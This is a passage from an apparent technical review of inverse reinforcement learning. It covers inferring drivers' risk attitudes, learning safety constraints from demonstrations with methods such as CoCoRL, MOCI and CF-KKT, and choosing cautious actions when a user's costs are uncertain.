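where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The observer looks for the offsets and cost weights that make the observed courses most probable. The search repeatedly adjusts both in the direction that raises this probability, and it may stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

This approach can tolerate mistakes. Suppose the driver can choose a gap of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, β is 50, and the observer knows the costs. If the upper limit on the braking probability is 0.3, the driver chooses the three gaps with probabilities of about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If the driver chooses 0.3 nine times and slips to 0.1 once, the data are almost three million times as probable under an upper limit of 0.3 as under a limit of 0.1. With the halfspace method, the single slip would rule out every probability above 0.1.

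In exchange, Singh and colleagues give up both guarantees. The fitted envelope may leave out part of the true one, and they have no proof that the predicted actions converge to the expert's. Because the envelope is not a conservative outer approximation, the observer may understate a risk as easily as overstate it. A limit that never affects a worst case also has no effect on the likelihood, so its fitted value depends on where the search started. The halfspace method would leave such a limit unconstrained, which at least shows that the data contained no information about it.

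### The simulator study

Singh and colleagues tested the new method on ten people in a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants again had to follow an erratic leader. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader carried on, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres and their timing, but again not the probabilities. Each person had about a minute to learn the controls, a minute to provide training data and a minute for the test.

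The model had a planning horizon of two decisions, with 15 possible courses for the first stage and five for the second. Each stage began 0.7 seconds before a decision and ended 0.8 seconds after it. The cost had six features: following the leader too closely, falling too far behind it, differing from it in speed, accelerating jerkily, being offset sideways from it, and leaving the road.

The baseline was a standard maximum-entropy model with the same features and planning horizon but its own fitted weights. It assumed that participants minimised expected cost under the true probabilities. The table gives the average percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced prediction error.

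| Participant | Forward position | Forward speed | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (very cautious) | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| 5 (unsure of the probabilities) | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 (close to risk-neutral) | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 |
| Average of all ten | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average. The fitted envelope put the probability of braking between about 0.5 and 0.85, although the true value was 0.3. The risk-sensitive model occasionally did worse than the risk-neutral model for this participant, but only when the cars were five or six lengths apart. It did better when they were close. At one such moment, it assigned a probability of about 0.89 to the participant braking, which is what happened, while the risk-neutral model's most likely predictions had the participant moving even closer to the leader.

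Participant 5 is harder to interpret. The fitted envelope gave the leader a very low probability of braking and a wide range of probabilities of accelerating. Singh and colleagues connect this uncertainty with the participant's habit of braking early to keep a safe distance. But someone who thinks the leader will hardly ever brake has little reason to brake early. The envelope may be compensating for something the cost features leave out.

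Participant 4 stayed about three car lengths behind and had an envelope with little spread or bias. The two models predicted this participant's forward motion about equally well, as expected, because the risk-sensitive model includes risk neutrality as a special case.

The sideways results are less reassuring. Singh and colleagues expected little improvement there because the danger came mainly from the leader's acceleration and braking, and they note that the sideways errors were small for both models. But the average sideways gain was as large as the forward gain in percentage terms, and even participant 4 had a sideways gain of 12 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the risk-sensitive model's flexibility rather than participants' caution.

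### Can the cost explain everything?

Singh and colleagues use the weights that each model learned for the four features that matter most for forward motion to answer a possible objection. The objection is that participant 2 simply dislikes being close to the leader, and that a risk-neutral model with the right weights would do just as well.

| Weight on | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
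|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being too close | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Being too far back | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

They describe participant 2's two sets of weights as extremely similar and conclude that the risk measure must account for the 22 per cent improvement. For participant 5, they argue that the improvement required both different weights and a risk measure.

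The weights for participant 2 are not quite so similar. The weight on being too close, which matters most in a potential collision, is about twice as large in the risk-sensitive model. A better argument is that fitting the risk-neutral model could also have produced that weight, but the weights that best fitted the training data still predicted worse. This is evidence that reweighting these six features cannot replace the risk measure.

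It is also more than the running example could provide, because there a higher weight on near-collisions has the same effect as a higher probability of braking. In the simulator, the two are not fully interchangeable because the features apply whatever the leader does. But the evidence does not rule out other cost functions. Singh and colleagues chose the features by hand, along with constants such as how steeply the cost of closeness rises. With a steeper curve, a risk-neutral model might have reproduced some of participant 2's caution.

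### A fairer rival

In both studies, the risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, which nobody had told the participants. This put the model at a severe disadvantage in the joystick study, where the leader slowed down in only one pick out of 40 on average. A practice minute contained 30 picks, so a participant had a 47 per cent chance of finishing it without seeing the leader slow down. Someone who guessed that the probability was 0.1 would keep further back than the risk-neutral model predicted, even if they were not averse to risk.

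A fairer comparison would fit a single probability distribution to each participant and assume that the participant minimised the expected cost under it. With four manoeuvres, this requires three numbers in addition to the cost weights, while the envelope requires eight limits. If the envelope still predicted new data better, that would be evidence that people guard against a range of probabilities. Neither study includes this comparison, so the reported gains may come from replacing the true probabilities with ones closer to what participants believed, rather than from assuming the worst case.

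The two explanations often lead to the same behaviour. On the first road of the running example, a driver with an envelope from 0.1 to 0.3 leaves the same gap as one who believes that the probability is exactly 0.3. On the road to the toll bridge, however, the driver with the envelope leaves a gap of 0.1, while the other leaves 0.3. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by including some situations in which the leader's braking is the worse outcome and some in which it is the better one.

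The samples are also small. Each study had ten participants, who each supplied about a minute of training data and a minute of test data from a single session. In the simulator study, the prediction of forward position improved for all ten, which is stronger evidence than eight out of ten. But all ten faced the same sequence of manoeuvres, so an oddity in that sequence could have affected every result. Because the training and test data came from the same session, the studies also did not test whether a person's envelope stays the same on another day or road, although a stable attitude to risk is the main reason for learning the envelope.

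Nobody knows the participants' true envelopes, so the researchers could check only the model's predictions, and very different envelopes can produce the same predictions. The matches between learned envelopes and driving styles are encouraging, but the researchers judged the styles from the same kind of behaviour they used to fit the model.

### Later tests on people, animals and robots

A recent study of road users includes some of the controls that the driving experiments lacked, though it infers foresight, not attitude to risk. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyses 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim's group instead learns one reward and several policies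 with different planning horizons, then estimates how much weight a person gives to each policy in each situation.

They tested the model on road layouts and traffic scenarios held out of the training data. The table gives the share of individual actions that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Crossing on foot | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method with an unlimited horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
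| Several horizons, fixed weights within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Several horizons, weights that vary with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying the participants' actions | 0.689 | 0.794 |

The second row shows the kind of comparison model that the driving experiments lacked. This model has as many adjustable parameters as the full model and differs only in the feature being tested, so the gap between the second and third rows is good evidence that foresight varies with the situation.

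Copying (the last row) learned no reward and still predicted single actions best, so accurate predictions may not show that a method has learned the right reward. The full model was slightly better at reproducing how often each participant succeeded over a whole episode, with an average error of 17.8 percentage points for crossing and 11.9 for overtaking, compared with 19.0 and 14.1 for copying. Neither driving experiment included a copying method, so it remains unclear whether a learned cost and envelope would have beaten one.

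Foresight can also look like caution. A driver may stay well back because they are thinking further ahead than other drivers, rather than because they fear the worst. Singh and colleagues gave every participant the same horizon of two picks, so under their method a difference in foresight could appear as a difference in attitude to risk.

Kim and colleagues also compared their estimates with questionnaires. People whose inferred foresight varied less tended to report more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.295. The correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for task performance. On the highway, people who described themselves as more impulsive changed their foresight more when a car was close ahead, but the corresponding result for pedestrians was not significant. These links are tentative, but the approach would also suit risk envelopes.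 The pedestrians also completed a separate task in which they chose between gambles with known and unknown probabilities. If a person's learned envelope predicted those choices, that would be much stronger evidence for the envelope than predicting another minute of their driving.

None of three other recent studies learns both a cost and a risk envelope from people, so the experiment with ten drivers in the simulator remains the main evidence that the combination works. Tung and colleagues learned reward weights and the parameters of prospect theory together, but only from simulated users, and left tests with people to future work. When the simulated user was risk-neutral, their risk-sensitive learner did worse than the simpler one because it had to estimate extra parameters that brought no benefit. Lazzati and Metelli supplied the reward in their questionnaire, and Wu and colleagues fixed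 the risk measure in their work with mice and simulated robots.

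## Recovering constraints instead of costs

A driver may always stay well back from the car ahead because an employer requires it, rather than out of caution. An observer who mistakes this rule for a preference will predict the driver's behaviour badly once the driver changes jobs. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers such rules from the behaviour of experts who obey them.

### Two meanings of "cost"

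Researchers usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds limits to the ordinary kind. The expert looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

J_j(π) ≤ ξ_j for every constraint j.

Here J_j(π) is the expected discounted total of some quantity c_j, such as hours at the wheel, and ξ_j is the largest total allowed. Most papers call c_j a "cost", although the expert does not try to minimise it. For example, a lorry driver who may work nine hours complies with the rule just as well by working all nine as by stopping after eight. The term *constraint cost* avoids this confusion. The policies that satisfy every constraint form the *safe set*.

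*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. If constraint costs are never negative and the limit is zero, the constraint is hard, and no permitted trajectory can incur any constraint cost. A positive limit makes the constraint soft, because the expected total can stay within the limit even if a few trajectories far exceed it. For example, if a crash has a constraint cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred satisfies the constraint.

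Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can fail when a constraint is treated as a penalty in the reward, as Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. For example, a courier robot that may use a fast corridor on at most half its trips uses the fast and slow corridors equally often. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must value the two corridors equally. But under such a reward, using the fast corridor on every trip is also optimal, even though it violates the constraint.

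A penalty shared between tasks can't explain the robot's behaviour either. If speed is worth 1 when the robot carries ordinary parcels and 2 when it carries urgent ones, it still splits its trips equally in both tasks. The penalty on the fast corridor would therefore have to be exactly 1 for ordinary parcels and exactly 2 for urgent ones.

### When the observer knows what the expert wants

An observer watches a driver who faces no uncertainty and wants the smallest possible gap. The observer knows this and sees the driver leave a gap of 0.3. The driver would have preferred any smaller gap, so all smaller gaps must be forbidden. The observer learns nothing about larger gaps, because this driver would avoid them whether or not a rule forbade them.

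Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, apply this reasoning to whole trajectories. The observer knows the cost that the expert minimises (a cost in the ordinary sense), how the system moves, and where each task starts and ends. If a demonstration is optimal, any cheaper trajectory that meets these known requirements must break the unknown constraint somewhere. The method has four steps:

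1. Sample cheaper trajectories, by repeatedly moving a random distance in a random direction without leaving the set of cheaper trajectories.
2. Divide the space into cells, each of which is either safe or unsafe.
3. Mark every cell that a demonstration visits as safe, and require every cheaper trajectory to cross at least one unsafe cell.
4. Test each remaining cell by assuming that it is safe. If no way of labelling the other cells then meets all the requirements, the cell must be unsafe.

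Suppose a robot makes a long detour when it could have gone through cells A and B, or through A and C. The observer knows only that each shortcut contains at least one unsafe cell. Either A is unsafe, or B and C both are. If another demonstration passes through B, then B is safe and A must be unsafe, but C could be safe or unsafe.

A lower-cost trajectory that differs from the demonstration in many places is weak evidence, because any of the new cells could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues learn more from each sample by changing only a short stretch of the demonstration. If only one point differs, its cell must be unsafe.

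A 25-cell grid with a U-shaped unsafe region illustrates the benefit. The expert always takes the shortest permitted path. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ possible unsafe regions, or about 34 million. The table gives the number that remain after the demonstrations.

| Demonstrations seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
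| Also using cheaper trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further demonstration could distinguish the last three, because they differ in two cells and no shortest-path task has a shorter route that crosses just one of those cells.

If the system moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, the observer can also prove states unsafe only within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. A trajectory that goes deeper must also enter this outer layer, and the layer alone could explain why the expert avoided that trajectory. The proven set is therefore an inner approximation of the unsafe region, often a much smaller one. On a grid, however, the proven set can extend past the edge of the unsafe region by a bounded distance if the cells line up with the region but the observer checks a continuous path only at intervals.

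The argument also depends on the expert being optimal. If the demonstration may cost up to 10 per cent more than the optimum, the observer can infer only that trajectories costing less than 1/1.1 of the expert's cost are unsafe. For example, if a driver's cost is the gap itself and the demonstrated gap is 0.3, the observer can rule out only gaps below about 0.27. With human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues used a softer rule, treating trajectories below 90 per cent of the human's cost as certainly unsafe and steadily reducing that probability to zero as the cost approached the human's.

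### Why inferred constraints become too strict

Scobee and Sastry look among the remaining possibilities for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. They use a maximum-entropy model in which a permitted trajectory has probability proportional to exp(total reward) and a forbidden one has probability zero. Forbidding trajectories the expert never took raises the probability of the demonstrated ones, because the probabilities must still sum to one.

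For example, suppose a driver can choose from only three gaps. The reward for a gap u is −10u, so the driver prefers small gaps, and every demonstration has a gap of 0.3.

| Gaps forbidden | Probability of a gap of 0.3 | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12 | −2.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The driver's failure to choose a gap of 0.1 is strong evidence of a rule. The failure to choose 0.5 is hardly evidence, since the driver would rarely want it, but forbidding it still improves the fit. Maximising likelihood alone would therefore mean forbidding everything the expert has not done. To keep the constraints to a minimum, algorithms of this kind add one at a time and stop when the gain in log-likelihood falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the observer forbids only the gap of 0.1, but lowering the threshold to 0.05 also rules out the harmless gap of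 0.5.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, trace the same excess to thin data and remedy it with several tasks. They treat the inference as a game between a learner, which maximises the known reward under the current constraint, and an adversary, which picks the constraint c that most sharply separates the learner from the expert:

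maximise J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) over the candidate constraints c,

where π is the learner's policy and π_E the expert's. If the learner explores at random, it occasionally reaches every accessible state, and the adversary gains by forbidding all those the expert never visited.

On a single task, the learner still ends up with a good policy. If the true constraint is among the candidates, the policy earns at least as much reward as the expert, and after enough rounds its true constraint cost exceeds the expert's by at most an arbitrarily small amount. The expert must be safe but need not be optimal. However, the learned constraint may be useless on other tasks, because it can forbid behaviour they require.

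When several tasks share a constraint, the adversary has fewer opportunities to forbid behaviour that the constraint allows. Suppose that on another task the driver is known to want the largest possible gap, and keeps a gap of 0.8. The observer can then forbid every gap above 0.8 but not 0.8 itself, which a learner with only the first task might have forbidden.

Identifying one constraint exactly takes many different expert policies. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 100 for a 5 by 5 grid with four actions. Each policy must be optimal, each expert must be able to earn more reward without the constraint, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. They also prove a more practical result for tasks that arrive at random. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints,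 and with 1/ε² for an accuracy of ε. The learner is then about as safe and as successful as the expert on average over new tasks, but the learned constraint may still permit something dangerous on a rare task.

The experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where walking through a wall incurred a constraint cost. The ten tasks had different starting points and goals. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not help. The method recovered the real walls approximately when it had to fit one constraint to all ten tasks at once.

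### When the observer does not know what the expert wants

An observer who doesn't know the expert's aim can't tell whether any alternative would have been better, and so can't infer constraints from what the expert avoided. The observer can conclude only that the demonstrated behaviour was allowed.

This is still enough to guarantee that some gaps are safe. Suppose the observer sees gaps of 0.3 and 0.5 from drivers with unknown aims, and knows that every constraint has the form a × u ≤ b for some numbers a and b. Any such constraint that holds at 0.3 and 0.5 also holds at every gap in between. But constraints that allow only this range would also fit the observations, so no gap outside it is certain to be safe.

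| Gap | Driver wants the smallest gap and keeps 0.3 | Aims unknown, gaps of 0.3 and 0.5 seen |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | forbidden | unknown |
| 0.3 | safe | safe |
| between 0.3 and 0.5 | unknown | safe |
| 0.5 | unknown | safe |
| above 0.5 | unknown | unknown |

Lindner and colleagues generalise this to policies. They assume that each constraint cost is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. Let f(π) be a policy's expected feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Each J_j(π) is then a weighted sum of the entries of f(π). If a policy's totals are a mixture of those of safe policies π₁ and π₂, with shares λ and 1 − λ, then

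J_j = λ J_j(π₁) + (1 − λ) J_j(π₂) ≤ ξ_j.

The CoCoRL algorithm collects the feature totals of all the demonstrations and takes their *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains them. Every policy with totals inside the hull is safe, regardless of the demonstrators' goals or how poorly they pursued them. The flat sides of the hull act as new constraints, so the observer can give a robot a new reward and use a standard constrained planner to find a policy within those constraints.

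They also prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe. For any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and constraints makes all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. Knowing that the demonstrators were optimal would therefore not enlarge the set unless the observer also knew something about their rewards.

The hull grows as more demonstrators are added. If rewards are linear in the features, some optimal policy always lies at a corner of the true safe set, so optimal demonstrators with varied aims gradually reveal the corners. A corner that is optimal only for unlikely rewards may stay hidden, but a robot with a similar range of tasks is unlikely to need it. Lindner and colleagues use this to bound the number of demonstrations needed. If the safe set has 20 corners, about 2,400 demonstrations give a robot with a new reward at least a 95 per cent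 chance of doing as well as if it knew the true constraints.

Their bound for demonstrators who make random mistakes is far weaker. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 1, it requires about three billion demonstrations for the same guarantee. The bound also gets worse as the demonstrators become more rational, even though perfect rationality is the easy case, so it is probably a poor guide to how much data the method needs in practice.

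In experiments on 10 by 10 grids, rules limited how often an agent could enter certain cells. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their reward approached the best that was safely achievable as demonstrations were added. None of three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning was safe, although one was given the demonstrators' rewards. Choosing the best of the demonstrated policies worked just as well as CoCoRL at first. When the researchers removed the random slips from the agent's movements, the chosen policy broke the rules. CoCoRL still worked because its limits apply to feature totals, which a planner can recompute for the new environment.

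The researchers also simulated a car at a crossroads. CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right, then had to drive straight on. In another test, it learned among defensive drivers and then faced aggressive ones. It stayed safe throughout and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, the planner sometimes found no policy inside the hull, so the car defaulted to standing still before the crossroads. The inverse reinforcement learning methods usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

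### What the features have to contain

Whether every policy in the hull is safe depends on the features. With the gap as the only feature, the hull from 0.3 to 0.5 contains every policy with an *average* gap in that range, including one that alternates between gaps of 0 and 0.8. That policy is safe if the rule concerns the average, but not if the rule forbids ever coming closer than 0.3. Representing the stricter rule requires another feature that counts how often the gap falls below 0.3.

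An observer who does not trust any short list of features can use a separate feature for every state and action. If these are finite in number, this covers every constraint of the required form. But a gap of 0.4 is then just a different action from the demonstrated gaps of 0.3 and 0.5, and the hull contains only policies that switch between those two. Kim and colleagues make a related objection to CoCoRL, that a learner restricted to replaying old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Their method can generalise further because they supply a set of plausible constraints and the reward for each task, whereas CoCoRL relies on its features to generalise.

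### Rewards under known constraints

An observer may instead know the rules, such as a legal minimum gap, and want to infer the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a rule can prevent the observer from recovering part of the reward.

In their example, an expert chooses repeatedly between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and errs at random. Without restrictions, the expert would choose the better action 88 per cent of the time, but a rule caps this at 75 per cent. An observer who ignores the rule infers that the rewards differ by about 1.1, because an unrestricted expert with that difference would choose the better action 75 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the rule learns only that the difference is at least 1.1, since an expert with a stronger preference would reach the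 same cap.

The general theorem describes every reward consistent with the expert's behaviour. If the expert takes every action with positive probability in every state, and no constraint is at its limit, the observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping, the same ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found. Each constraint at its limit adds another ambiguity, because the observer can add any positive multiple of that constraint's cost to the reward without changing the expert's best policy.

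These ambiguities matter once the rules or the environment change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a set of inferred rewards generalisable if all of them lead to the same behaviour under the new conditions. They prove that, for experts of this kind, the rewards generalise to all constraint limits and all small changes in the transition probabilities only if they differ only by a constant. Even shaping prevents this generalisation, because whether a change to the reward counts as shaping depends on the transition probabilities.

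The observer can avoid the problem by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features, chosen so that no nonzero combination of them could also arise from shaping and constraint costs. If the true reward belongs to this restricted class, it is the only reward in the class that fits. An observer who knows the dynamics can check the condition on the features before collecting any data, but not whether the true reward belongs to the class.

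### Which way the errors go

The word "conservative" can describe opposite errors in these methods, so it matters which set an observer has learned.

| What the observer learns | What is certain | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the unsafe set | everything in it is forbidden | permitting something dangerous |
| An inner approximation of the safe set | everything in it is safe | forbidding something harmless |
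| An outer approximation of the risk envelope | it contains the expert's envelope | overstating a risk |
| The most likely constraints | nothing | either permitting or forbidding too much |

A robot that avoids only the cells that Chou and colleagues' method proves unsafe may still drive into the middle of an obstacle, if it can jump over the outer layer or if the proven cells leave a gap. A robot that stays inside CoCoRL's hull may reject a safe route. When the observer knows some aims but not others, it can use both the proven unsafe cells and the hull, and treat the space between them as undecided, much as Lazzati and colleagues do with rewards.

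Imperfect demonstrations also cause different errors depending on the method. If a driver could have kept a gap of 0.3 but keeps 0.4 for no particular reason, an observer who believes the driver wants the smallest gap wrongly forbids everything from 0.3 to 0.4. This does not harm CoCoRL, which only needs demonstrations to be safe. But if a driver breaks the rule and keeps 0.2, CoCoRL would certify every gap from 0.2 to 0.5 as safe.

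### Mixed preferences and better demonstrations

Real driving datasets mix people with different aims and seldom record those aims. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to recover the experts' preferences and their shared constraints together. Their algorithm, MOCI, estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each of several types of expert, fits reward weights to each type, and then adds forbidden states by the likelihood rule. It repeats these steps, and the user has to choose the number of types.

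In a 5 by 5 grid, some experts preferred grass and others preferred rocks, while water was off limits to both. MOCI's mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. Modelling more than one type probably explains little of this improvement. When the researchers ran MOCI with one type instead of two, the average error over 50 datasets rose only from 0.023 to 0.027, which is small compared with the variation between datasets. MOCI also marked some tiles as forbidden only because neither type of expert had gone there. With two types, about 13 per cent of the states it marked as forbidden were in fact allowed.

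Better-chosen demonstrations could reduce such errors. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, by Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), describes an algorithm that selects which demonstrations to request. It represents the unknown constraint with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. In each round, the algorithm draws several plausible constraints from this model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It then picks a start and a goal that should make the expert's best path touch the real boundary near that point. If an obstacle bulges, the start and goal lie on either side of the bulge, so the shortest path has to bend around it.

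The algorithm uses the KKT conditions to find where a path touches the boundary and which way the boundary faces, then adds this information to the model. Qiu and colleagues tested it on simulated vehicles with four and twelve state variables and on a real robot arm with seven joints, where it recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random. Like Chen and colleagues' active method for risk envelopes, the algorithm requires someone to be able to arrange the situations the expert faces.

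### Learning without unsafe data

Many methods for inferring constraints explore during training or need recordings of behaviour that may break the rules, and both are undesirable for a car. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids both by generating the unsafe behaviour in a model.

In CF-KKT, the observer knows the reward but not the dynamics. The method learns the dynamics from safe demonstrations, makes small random changes to the expert's controls, and simulates the results. It labels a changed trajectory as forbidden if the trajectory earns more than the expert's, counting the estimated value of the state where it ends. Chou's 2018 paper makes the same inference with known dynamics. Training also favours constraints under which the demonstrations roughly satisfy the KKT conditions.

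The labels are provably correct if the expert is globally optimal and the model and value estimates are exact. Even then, a higher-reward trajectory needs to violate the constraint at only one step, but CF-KKT penalises the average over all its steps, so it may forbid some harmless states along the way.

In four mazes, CF-KKT's estimate of the unsafe region overlapped the true one by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from possibly unsafe recordings, scored 0.425. In five harder tasks with simulated robots, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints still broke the rules, but 34.6 to 96.8 per cent less often than those trained with ICSDICE's. One robot was in an area it had to avoid for about 15 steps in every 1,000, down from 82 with ICSDICE.

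If the observer knows the form of the constraint and has to estimate only one number, a single demonstration can be enough. For a simulated running robot that had to stay in front of a line at −3, the observer estimated the line at −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same rule, the estimate was −2.05, which wrongly forbids the safe ground between −3 and −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link this larger error to demonstrations that did not fit the KKT conditions well.

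Some researchers learn a policy directly, without recovering the constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) do this in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* with SafeQIL, an adaptation of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action. SafeQIL trains a classifier to recognise states that resemble the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty and discourages value estimates higher than that of a comparable demonstrated action. This gives an agent that strays an incentive to return to familiar states.

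People used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table compares SafeQIL's average constraint cost per episode with that of a standard learner that ignored the constraints. It also gives the rewards of SafeQIL and the demonstrators.

| Task | Constraint cost, unconstrained | Constraint cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
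| Circle within a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the constraint cost by between 30 and 92 per cent, but the human demonstrators had a constraint cost of zero in every task. In the button task, SafeQIL's results varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 73, which was larger than the mean. In the circling task, a rival method had a lower constraint cost than SafeQIL, at 5.5, and almost the same reward.

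### Expected limits and cautious experts

None of these four recent methods infers a risk measure. MOCI handles only hard constraints, and its inventors say it cannot represent limits on the probability of a violation. Qiu's and Zhang's groups also work with hard constraints, and SafeQIL learns from expected totals. CoCoRL and the method of Kim and colleagues limit expected constraint costs. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe another method, Uncertainty-Aware ICRL, as learning risk-sensitive constraints from the whole distribution of outcomes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite Majumdar and colleagues, who suggest that experts may minimise a coherent risk measure, but use only expected values in their own work.

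Replacing the expected value with a risk measure would not be a small change, because the safety of mixtures can depend on it. Take a limit of 5 on the CVaR at a level of 0.2, the average over the worst fifth of outcomes. A policy with a certain constraint cost of 5 just meets it. So does a policy that costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Choosing between the two by tossing a coin gives a cost of 10 with probability 0.05 and a cost of 5 with probability 0.5, so the worst fifth averages

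(0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 5) / 0.2 = 6.25.

Each policy is safe on its own, but the mixture of the two is not. The mixture would be safe if the expert were cautious only about the disturbances and not about the coin, because the mixture's worst-case expected cost would then be at most the average of the two policies' worst cases.

An observer who wrongly assumes that a driver is risk-neutral can also mistake caution for a rule. In the original driving example, suppose the leader brakes with probability 0.2, but the driver guards against a probability of 0.3 and keeps a gap of 0.3. The observer computes an expected cost of 0.17 for this gap and a lower one for every gap between 0.1 and 0.3. By the reasoning of Chou and colleagues, all of those gaps must be forbidden, although a gap of 0.05 might still be allowed. A sensible rule would not forbid those gaps and allow a smaller one, so the observer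 should suspect the assumption about risk. If the driver could not leave a gap below 0.1, however, the same mistake would produce a believable minimum gap of 0.3.

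## Acting cautiously when the cost remains uncertain

A robot may have to act before anyone knows what its user wants. Suppose a self-driving car has to set the gap to the car ahead for a new passenger. Its designers know that the car ahead brakes with probability 0.3, but not how this passenger weighs falling behind against a near-collision. They can plan for an average passenger or choose a gap that protects this one if their guess about the passenger's preferences is wrong.

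A cautious learner guards against having inferred the wrong cost, whereas a risk-averse expert guards against bad outcomes, such as the leader braking. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, call uncertainty about outcomes aleatoric and uncertainty about the reward epistemic. Majumdar and colleagues infer the expert's attitude to aleatoric risk from behaviour, but designers choose the learner's attitude to epistemic risk.

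### One gap for two possible passengers

Suppose the passenger is equally likely to have the weights of the careful driver from the earlier example, 0.2 on falling behind and 0.8 on a near-collision, or those of the hurried driver, which are the reverse. The expected costs at a gap u are

careful: 0.14u² + 0.24(1 − u)²

hurried: 0.56u² + 0.06(1 − u)².

The careful passenger prefers a gap of 0.63 and the hurried one a gap of 0.10. The average of their costs is lowest at 0.30. Widening the gap from there lowers the careful passenger's cost and raises the hurried one's, and the two are equal at about 0.40. That gap minimises the larger cost.

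| Gap | Careful | Hurried | Average | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.130 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.130 |
| 0.35 | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.119 |
| 0.40 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

The first half of the move, from 0.30 to 0.35, lowers the worse cost by about 0.012 and raises the average by only 0.001, because the average is nearly flat around its minimum. The second half lowers the worse cost by 0.009 and raises the average by 0.003.

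These figures depend on how the weights are scaled, which made no difference when the observer was only inferring costs. Both sets of weights sum to one, but doubling the hurried passenger's weights would describe exactly the same behaviour while moving the gap with the lowest worst-case cost from 0.40 to 0.26. A learner that compares costs across possible passengers needs a common scale, and behaviour alone cannot provide one.

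### Why matching averages can miss the tail

Ho and Ermon introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) in 2016. It trains two neural networks against each other. One controls the agent, and the other learns a cost function that assigns higher costs to the agent's behaviour than to the expert's. The agent improves until it takes each action in each state about as often as the expert does. Its average total cost then matches the expert's under any cost function, because that average depends only on these frequencies.

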